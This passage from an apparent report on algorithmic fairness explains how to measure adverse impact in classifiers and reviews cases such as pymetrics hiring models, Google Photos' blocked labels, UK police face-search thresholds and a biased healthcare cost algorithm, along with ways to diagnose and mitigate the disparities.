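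Suppose a tool screens 200 applicants from each group for job 1 and recommends 80 from group A and 56 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The combined rate is 136/400 = 0.34, which gives

*z* = (0.40 − 0.28) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.12 / 0.047 ≈ 2.5

The ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is above 1.96, so the result counts as adverse impact.

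Both conditions are needed. With only 50 applicants in each group, the same selection rates would give a *z* of 1.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, rates of 50% and 48% would give a *z* of 2.8 but a ratio of 0.96, so the difference is probably real but small.

The impact ratio can also look harmless when nearly everyone gets the good outcome. If a bank's fraud filter approves 99% of payments from one group and 98% from another, the ratio is 0.99, although the second group's payments are blocked twice as often. Comparing the rates of the bad outcome is better in such cases.

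The z-test also works for error rates. In the comment filter example at the start of the report, 100 of 1,000 harmless comments from group A were flagged, and 60 of 1,200 from group B. That gives a *z* of 4.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. With the same error rates but only 20 harmless comments per group, two wrongly flagged in one and one in the other, *z* is only 0.6, and the difference could easily be chance.

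### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose the same tool also screens 200 applicants from each group for job 2, where it favours group B:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 for B | 2.5 |
| Job 2 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 154 of 200 (77%) | 0.91 for A | 1.6 |
| Both jobs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 for B | 0.7 |

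The federal guidelines assess each job separately because an employer fills each job separately. The combined ratio of 0.95 looks fine, but it does not help the people in group B who wanted job 1.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 40% of each group's applicants are recommended for job 1 and 70% for job 2. If 300 of group B's 400 applicants choose job 1, 300 of group A's 400 choose job 2, and the rest choose the other job, the pooled rates are 47.5% for group B and 62.5% for group A, a ratio of 0.76.

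### Racial disparities at pymetrics

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 employees who already held that job play the games. Their results were the positive training examples, and random profiles from pymetrics' database were the negative ones. The label therefore recorded whether someone already held the job, so the model learned to find applicants who played like current employees.

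The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applications. Employers probably rejected most of the others without a human looking at them, since each position received about 2,400 applications.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics checked it for discrimination by comparing its recommendation rates by race and sex among people who had played the games in the past. It retrained or abandoned any model that failed the four-fifths rule. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues inspected the code and tried to get a biased model through these checks with manipulated data, but they were unable to, and pymetrics passed the audit.

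With all positions pooled, Bommasani and colleagues also found no adverse impact. The tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. Their other overall ratio for Black applicants, 0.84, is also above 0.8. It is presumably lower because it averages the ratios of the separate positions.

They then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants with a recorded race:

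| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates are equal. Starting with the smallest, it compares the *k*th of *m* p-values with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the 100th. The method finds the last p-value within its limit and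 counts that result and all those before it as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to at most 5%.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected count is still relevant because the EEOC may investigate a single employer. But 10.6% is the better measure of how common the problem was across the vendor's positions.

The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, 25.9% of all applications from that group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of *applicants*, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If these positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black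 people would have got through. The same calculation gives 29,320 for applications from Asian people.

The problem looked wider when race and sex were considered together. Among Black women who had reported their race and sex, 51% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

Grouping positions by broad occupation was not enough to reveal the problem. For business and financial jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, yet 13.9% of the positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only group with an overall ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

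The study also found that the same people were often rejected repeatedly. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, that share would have been about 3%. One reason is that pymetrics stored game results and reused them for applications made within 330 days. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant could get the same score at a second company.

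To see whether anyone was shut out completely, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But when people applied only to positions similar to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, total rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently.

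### What the study does not explain

The per-position results are strong evidence of a disparity, but not of its cause. In Smith's (2026) interview with the researchers in *Q&A*, Bana said that they had no causal evidence. She guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk-taking with balloons, and people who have been poor may treat risk differently. She also suspected that many employers' current workforces were not very diverse, which would affect what the models learned.

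Neither guess explains why models that passed the company's checks later failed on applicants. One plausible reason is that pymetrics checked them on past players, who Wilson and colleagues had warned might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. The company's practice of retesting models after release and replacing those that failed reassured them, but they did not audit that step or the models that pymetrics had customised for clients.

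The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job or how accurately the models predicted this. They also did not know whom the employers hired, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. Adverse impact can lead to a legal investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring tool illegal. The EEOC's standard also may not apply to the many applicants who lived outside the United States.

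*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The closest thing to a response is a July 2025 audit that predates the study, presented in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* and done for New York City's law on hiring software. Every published impact ratio for 2024 was above 0.9, and Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%.

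This does not refute the study, because the audit pooled all the positions, as the company's earlier analysis had. A pooled ratio of 0.9 was compatible with adverse impact in 82 positions before and could be again. The models may have improved, though, since the audit's data come from a later period.

### Missing group data

About 60% of the applicants in the study had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. In the 2025 audit, the share was 67% (317,513 of 474,711). Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count affected people whose race was unknown and had to exclude positions with too little data.

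For a single position, though, missing data can create an apparent disparity or hide a real one. Suppose each group in job 1 had 500 applicants, of whom only 200 reported their race. The recorded rates are 40% for group A and 28% for group B. If the tool recommended 48% of the other 300 people in group B, the group's true rate would be (56 + 144)/500 = 40%. If group A's true rate was also 40%, the recorded disparity would come entirely from differences in who reported their race.

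An investigator can check whether people who reported their race were recommended as often as those who did not. If the rates are very different, the results for the first group may not apply to the second. Some employers also collect data on race separately. In an internal study that Wilson and colleagues describe, pymetrics compared its own survey with clients' records and found practically no relationship between people's race or sex and their willingness to answer. This is encouraging, but the study covered only four clients, and most applicants in the later data still had no recorded race.

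Guessing race from names or addresses fills gaps in the race data but introduces errors. If two groups are the same size and the software assigns a random 20% of each to the other, selection rates of 40% and 28% appear as 37.6% and 30.4%. The measured ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the classifier appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

### Small samples

In small samples, a low impact ratio is often due to chance, especially when there are several groups. Suppose a tool is equally likely to recommend applicants from each of four groups, with a 50% chance for each applicant, and each group has 30 people. By chance alone, the highest group's rate will typically be about 59% and the lowest group's about 41%, a ratio of about 0.7.

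The z-test is meant to prevent false alarms like this, but it is unreliable in very small samples, where Fisher's exact test is the better choice. If a tool recommends 9 of 15 people from one group and 3 of 15 from another, *z* is 2.2, which looks significant. Fisher's test calculates the p-value directly from all the ways the 12 recommendations could have been split between the two groups. The result is 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

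A non-significant result does not show that the tool treats the groups equally. If the true rates are 40% and 28%, a z-test needs about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer people, the investigator should report the uncertainty and collect more data, for example by adding later applicants to the same position. Merging different positions to enlarge the sample brings back the problem of pooling.

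Some auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is a poor way to deal with small samples, because 2% of a large dataset can be a lot of people. The 2025 audit gave no impact ratio for the 2,440 applicants of two or more races. Their selection rate was 52.7%, which is 0.89 of the rate for Black applicants. That ratio is lower than any the audit published by race. The *z* for the difference between the two rates is about 5.9, so the group was easily large enough to test.

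### Who should do the audit

The company's own engineers usually have to save the input and reproduce the output, because they have the logs and the old versions of the model. But they have an interest in finding no disparity, so someone else should measure it, or at least check the measurement against the raw data.

Paying outside auditors is a problem because often only the company under audit is willing to do it. Wilson and colleagues dealt with this by having pymetrics pay their university a grant, all of it due before they delivered their findings. They published the contract, kept their tests secret from the company and could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems. In the 2025 audit, by contrast, Harver ran the tests itself, and the auditor, BABL AI, inspected samples of the data and gave an opinion on Harver's work.

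An independent audit is not enough if the company limits the questions. Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand not to test combinations of race and sex or question the four-fifths rule. Their contract was to check whether pymetrics' code did what the company said it did, not whether real applicants got equal treatment. Bommasani and colleagues could check how real applicants were treated because they had the individual outcomes and chose how to divide them. The company could remove confidential information from their paper but could not veto it.

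An employer that buys a screening tool should therefore ask for the results for each of its own positions, with the number of applicants in each group, before accepting a vendor's overall pass. The vendor's records cannot show how rejected applicants would have done. The employer can find out by letting a random sample of applicants skip the screening stage, as Bana suggests, and seeing how they get on. If those the tool would have rejected do just as well as the rest, the tool is turning away good applicants, and the employer has little reason to keep using it.

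## Blocking labels, changing thresholds and switching off

Finding out why a classifier discriminates can take weeks, and repairing it can take months, during which it keeps producing output. Within hours or days, before anyone knows the cause, its operator can block a label, change a threshold, have people review the output, or switch the classifier off, but none of these repairs the model.

### Blocking a label

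Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app grouped pictures by what was in them and let users search them by word. In late June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, posted on Twitter that the app had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". According to NDTV's *Google app mislabels black people as gorillas*, the Google engineer Yonatan Zunger replied within an hour and a half.

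After the first fix, Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for the word. In messages reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Zunger answered that the app should no longer make groups with that label. But searches could still return photos in which the software had not detected a face. Google also removed the whole label and the search term, a step NDTV described as temporary.

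IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder* quotes Zunger promising two longer-term fixes: a list of words to be careful about in photos of people, and better recognition of dark-skinned faces. He added that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons.

The block was meant to be temporary, but New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reported that it was still Google's remedy. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) described a test of four companies' apps on 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. Apple Photos also failed to find most primates, and its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as a photo of Gorilla Tape. Both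 apps could find lemurs, which look much less like humans. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals.

That test is the most recent firm evidence. The Museum of Failure's undated exhibit text *Google Photos* describes Google's block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but it is unclear whether either company still blocked these searches in 2026.

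Like any output filter, a block always removes the listed word but doesn't change the model's scores, so the next-highest tag can be just as bad. Suppose the model gives a portrait 0.60 for "gorilla", 0.25 for "chimpanzee" and 0.15 for "person". If the app deletes "gorilla" and shows the highest remaining tag, the user sees "chimpanzee". This is probably why both companies blocked nearly all primates.

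Google Lens, a later tool for searching the web with a photo, apparently recognised gorillas even though the label was blocked. When the reporters gave it a picture of a gorilla, it did not name the animal, but it displayed photos of other gorillas as similar images.

Blocking a label also doesn't prevent similar errors with other words or in other products. Apple's apparent block on primates did not stop its app from returning the grandmother's portrait for "dog". A former employee told The New York Times that, years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the problem before the product reached users.

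A narrower block would hide animal tags only when the software detects a person in the picture, so users could still search for gorillas. But the block wouldn't apply when the software missed the person, a problem Zunger raised in his message about undetected faces. If the software misses dark-skinned faces more often than light ones, the block would also fail more often for dark-skinned people, whom it is meant to protect.

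Most users lose little when the word is blocked, though the same block would be a much greater loss in an app for zoologists. The reporters found one complaint, posted on Apple's support forum in 2019, that the app could not find monkeys. A Google spokesman told them that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed with removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She noted that with billions of users, even a mistake that happens to one person in a billion will become known.

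Blocking labels also prevents users from seeing whether the model has improved. Google told the reporters that it had diversified its image data, but with the labels blocked, nobody outside the company could check what effect this had. Engineers can still check for improvement by running the unblocked model on a fixed set of test portraits and counting the animal tags. Without such a test, they have no good evidence for deciding when to lift the block.

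### Changing a threshold

Raising a threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, by amounts that can differ between groups. British police faced this problem when searching the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos that police took of people they had detained. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces in the database. If police set a threshold, the software returns only faces whose similarity score is high enough.

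*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of this software carried out for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The tests used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photos. The table gives two error rates for each group. The first is the share of searches for a person in the database that failed to find them. The second is the share of searches for a person *not* in the database that returned somebody.

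| Threshold | Asian people: missed / false match | Black people: missed / false match | White people: missed / false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0% / 43.7% | 0.2% / 51.0% | 0.3% / 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% / 4.0% | 0.8% / 5.5% | 1.3% / 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% / 0.2% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 3.1% / 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 2.1% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 0.0% | 8.7% / 0.0% |

On these photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false matches and loses few correct ones. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches but creates a new gap, because the software then misses 13.1% of Black people and 2.1% of Asian people.

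The two kinds of error harm different people. A miss mainly harms victims, since the police may not find the offender. A false match harms someone in the photo database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so a high false match rate for Black people mostly puts other Black people at risk.

Black women had the highest false match rates. At a threshold of 0.70, 71.6% of searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody, compared with 14.9% for a white woman, or about five times as many. At 0.80, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, or about 100 times as many. The stricter threshold produced far fewer false matches for both groups, although it looks much worse if judged by the ratio alone.

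These rates probably don't apply exactly to real searches. Security camera pictures are often less clear than the volunteers' photos. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so there are many more chances that a stranger's face will look similar.

The mix of people police search for also matters. The laboratory calculated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, white men would make up 29% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, the largest share of any group, because police arrest far more of them. Black women would make up 9%, although they account for only about 1% of arrests. Part of that excess comes from the test database, which contained as many Black women as white men.

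Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

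The complaint is understandable, but the number of leads does not show how many were right. In the laboratory's test, even the 0.90 threshold kept about 92% of the correct matches. If the number of leads fell by three quarters in practice, then either most of the lost leads were wrong, or the pictures police use score much lower than the test photos. Police could find out which by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold would remove.

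Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the decision. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about it more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

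The Home Office published the results in December 2025, but it and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that, which suggests the police were using one of them. At those thresholds, the groups' false match rates differ widely.

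The government's main remedy was to replace the algorithm. It had already bought a new one and planned to test it in police work in early 2026. It said the new algorithm could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software. Police had made 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% had returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the higher threshold, which suggests that police had not gone back to it, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches. In the same month as the inspectors' report, the Home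 Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

Changing a threshold is useful in an emergency because it is quick, but it is also easy to reverse. Like abstention, it does little about confident mistakes, such as giving a portrait a score of 0.99 for "dog".

### Having people review the output

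An organisation can leave the classifier's flags unchanged but require a person to approve each result before anyone acts on it. This was the police's main safeguard while they used the lower threshold. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks the operator's choice and must look for other evidence. According to the government's summary, police treat a match as intelligence and never act on it alone.

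Review works best when the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. A moderator can read the conversation around a comment, and a detective can check whether a suspect was in another city on the day of the crime. It also works when the mistake is obvious to a human, as with a portrait tagged "dog".

Comparing faces is harder because the software has picked the most similar faces out of millions. A wrong candidate may look a lot like the person in the picture, so a reviewer who only compares the two photos can easily make the same mistake as the software. Other evidence, such as phone records, is a better check because it does not depend on how the person looks.

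Reviewers may also trust the classifier too much. The inspectors found that some officers relied on possible matches without enough further checks. This is good evidence that excessive trust occurs even when the official procedure forbids it, but it does not show how often. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of the reason. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

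A second reviewer helps only if the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of false matches. If the second decides without knowing the first one's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second accepts whatever the first approved, 20% get through. Hiding the first answer and the similarity score from the second reviewer makes independence more likely. A manager can test for independence by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

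Even careful review can leave the relative disparity unchanged. Suppose the software runs 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, none of whom are in the database. At the 0.80 threshold, it returns a false match in 990 searches for Black women and 10 for white women. If reviewers reject 90% of the false matches in both groups, 99 remain for Black women and 1 for white women. Far fewer people are harmed, but the risk is still 99 times as high for Black women.

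Moderators who read only the comments that a filter flags can clear harmless ones but will not find the abuse that the filter misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged comments would reveal some of it, but it would take more staff time.

Paid staff cannot review a service like a private photo library because they would have to look at billions of personal pictures, so the natural reviewer is the user. The photographer who found the portrait under "dog" asked Apple for a way to mark a search result as wrong and send the picture in for training. That would have stopped the portrait from coming up again, but only after it had hurt someone.

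### Switching off

Of the four measures, only switching the classifier off stops all its errors, including those nobody has reported yet. It also ends everything useful that the classifier does. This loss is small if people can do the task themselves, as they could with Twitter's image cropping.

Twitter used to show a cropped preview of large photos in its feed. A model predicted which part of a photo would attract the most attention, and the software cropped the picture around that part. In 2020, users posted photos containing a Black person and a white person and complained that the preview tended to show the white one. Twitter studied the tool and in 2021 began showing ordinary photos uncropped. It also let users see how a picture would appear before they posted it, so that they could decide how to present it.

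The full title of *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), a study of the tool, mentions both the limitations of fairness metrics and the importance of agency, which are connected. Suppose a photo shows a Black person and a white person so far apart that the preview has room for only one. A cropper with equal selection rates would show the Black person in half of such photos and the white person in the other half. It would pass the statistical test but still cut somebody out of every picture, sometimes the person the photo was about. Returning the choice of crop to users prevents that mistake, because they know who the photo is about, while the model can only predict it.

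A classifier that is switched off can be hard to replace. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Switching off such a system stops it from wrongly flagging passers-by, but the police also lose its help in finding wanted people.

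Switching off a classifier can also move the problem elsewhere. If a website turns off its comment filter, moderators may fall behind and leave abuse online for longer. If an employer stops using a screening tool, managers may reject applicants because of their own prejudices, which are harder to measure than a model's scores. So the operator has to decide what will replace the classifier, and check the replacement too. An operator may also have to withdraw a classifier later if a repair fails.

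### Choosing a measure

Operators should first consider how much harm one more error would do. A degrading tag is unacceptable even once, so if the app can do without it, the operator should block it and any close substitutes the same day. If the app needs the tag, as a photo app needs "dog", it makes more sense to hide it on pictures with people and let users report any errors that get through.

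A new threshold is usually the better choice when errors are tolerable one at a time but too frequent in one group. The operator should first apply several thresholds to the saved scores and record both error rates for each group, as in the table above. This takes little time if the operator has reliable labels and group data. If no threshold gives acceptable rates for every group, a new one only changes who bears the errors.

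It also matters whether the operator can undo the harm. A website can restore a comment a day after deleting it, so it can reasonably keep its filter running while moderators review the deletions. Nobody can undo an arrest. In such cases a person should check the classifier's result before anyone acts on it, and if the operator cannot make that check reliable, the classifier should stay off until it is repaired.

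The decision to switch a model off also depends on how useful it is. Twitter's users could crop their own photos, so Twitter had little reason to keep a model that might insult them. A face search that helps to solve murders is more useful, which is a reason to keep it with a stricter threshold and independent review. Its usefulness justifies keeping the old threshold only if the police can show that the extra leads are mostly right.

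The measures also work in combination. A stricter threshold, for example, leaves reviewers with fewer cases and therefore more time for each.

All four measures are easy to reverse, so the operator should decide at the start who may lift a measure and on what evidence. Google's temporary removal of a label lasted at least eight years, while the police dropped their higher threshold after about a month because it produced fewer leads. Both would have had a better reason to keep or end the measure if they had written down a condition for lifting it, such as no animal tags on 30,000 varied test portraits, or a false match rate below a stated limit in every group.

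## Finding the cause

Blocking a label or raising a threshold gives the operator time to find out why the classifier discriminates. A repair aimed at the wrong cause can cost a lot and change nothing. If a photo tagger fails on dark-skinned faces because its training data contain few of them, adding photos of dark-skinned faces will help. But more records won't fix hospital software that ranks patients by the wrong quantity, because they will only make it predict that quantity more accurately.

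The parts of the system around the model are the quickest to check. Applying several thresholds to the saved scores shows whether the gap between groups comes mostly from the threshold. Comparing the raw inputs with what the model received shows whether the software alters one group's data more often, as pymetrics' software did when it filled in missing game results.

The raw inputs can be faulty too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Their accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin. Collecting more readings from the same device would not help, since the new readings would have the same fault.

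### Bias, variance and noise

If these checks find nothing, the investigator can look at the model and its training data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the gap between two groups' errors into three parts, each with its own repair.

Imagine drawing many training sets from the same population and training a model on each. For a person with given features, let *Y* be the recorded outcome, *y*\* the best possible prediction from those features, *ŷ* the prediction of one trained model, and *ȳ* the average prediction of all the models. With squared error, the three parts are:

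noise = average of (*Y* − *y*\*)²
bias = (*y*\* − *ȳ*)²
variance = average of (*ŷ* − *ȳ*)²

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible model, because people with the same features have different outcomes. Bias is the error that a model makes whichever training set it gets, usually because it is too simple to fit the pattern. The term is statistical here and does not refer to prejudice. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and it is usually largest for groups with few examples.

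Averaging each part over the members of a group *g* gives *N*_*g*, *B*_*g* and *V*_*g*, which add up to the group's average error. The gap between groups A and B is therefore

gap = |(*N*_A − *N*_B) + (*B*_A − *B*_B) + (*V*_A − *V*_B)|

The formula has the same form for false positive and false negative rates, but some terms then have weights that can be negative. For example, if most of the models are wrong about a person, variation between them lowers the error because a few will be right by luck.

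Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The programmer retrains the model on many random samples of the data and measures how much the predictions for the same people change.

A learning curve shows how much more data would help. The programmer trains on larger and larger parts of the data, measures each group's error on held-out examples, and fits a curve for each group:

error = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

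Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group, α and β describe how the error falls as *n* grows, and δ is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited data. Suppose group A's error is 0.08 + 2/√*n* and group B's is 0.10 + 2/√*n*. With 10,000 examples from A and 400 from B, the errors are 0.10 and 0.20. If the programmer collects another 9,600 examples from B, B's error falls to 0.12 and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. More data from the same source will not remove the remaining gap as long as both groups have equally many examples. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is often hard to estimate, because at realistic sample sizes it is hard to separate from the part of the error that still falls as *n* grows.

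The floor contains both bias and noise. To separate them, the programmer can train a different kind of model on the same data. Noise does not depend on the model, so any change in the gap that is not explained by a change in variance is due to bias. The programmer can also estimate noise directly by finding people with nearly identical features and checking how often their outcomes differ. This works badly when there are many features, because few people then have a close match.

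A group with high variance needs more examples, while high bias calls for a more flexible model. When Chen and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

When noise is high, the programmer needs better features. If two groups differ in noise, a model using the existing features can close the gap only by predicting worse than it could for at least one of them. Many of the penalties and thresholds described earlier close gaps in this way, which is one way levelling down happens. To decide which features to add, the programmer can sort people into clusters, such as occupations or illnesses, and look for the clusters where the gap is largest.

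### What the decomposition found in three datasets

Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and they left sex out of the features. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women.

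Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. With the full data, the gaps were 6.0 percentage points in false negative rates and 7.8 in false positive rates. But the fitted curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 and 8 points, so more data of the same kind would do little to narrow them. These figures are rough, because the margin of error on the women's false negative rate alone was 6.4 points.

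Overall error was higher for men than for women, and noise probably explains much of the gap. Comparing people with similar features put the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

The cluster method found a large gap among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay well, so Chen and colleagues suggested adding a feature that divides it into narrower ones. They did not test whether this would work.

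The same method led to different advice on other data. In a set of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% were of books by women, and a model that predicted the rating from the text had a squared error of 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for the rest. The two learning curves had almost the same floor, so the likely cause was a shortage of examples. Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of books by women. The error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men.

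In an intensive care unit, by contrast, more records did not seem to help. A model there used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which patients would die. Among patients with cancer, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

### Missing faces

The best-known case of a suspected shortage of examples is in face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photo. The standard test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they assembled photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, after the companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

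| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

For lighter-skinned men, every company's error rate was below 1% in both audits.

The second audit rules out noise as the main cause, at least for Microsoft and Face++. Their new software classified nearly all the same photos correctly, so the photos must have contained enough information. It is harder to tell a shortage of examples from a poor model, because the auditors could not inspect the training photos. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and the audit cannot separate the two effects.

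The second audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first did not. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that the first three companies improved because the first audit had named them, and not just because the whole field was getting better.

### When the label is wrong

Chen and colleagues deliberately left biased labels out of their analysis. Their formula splits error rates that are calculated from the recorded labels, so it cannot reveal when a label is wrong. The test for wrong labels is to compare people from different groups who received the same score from the classifier, using a measure, not derived from the label, of what the classifier is supposed to find.

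Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did this with a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The care, which included dedicated nurses and additional appointments, was meant for patients with complex health needs. The industry estimated that tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether the patients would benefit.

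Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The tool discriminated because it predicted medical costs, which its developers treated as a measure of need. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. People with poor access to care have lower medical costs than equally sick people with good access, so a model trained on costs gives them lower scores.

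An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because the tool predicted costs about equally well for both races. Cost would have been a reasonable label for a different purpose, such as setting next year's budget.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary of the study, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

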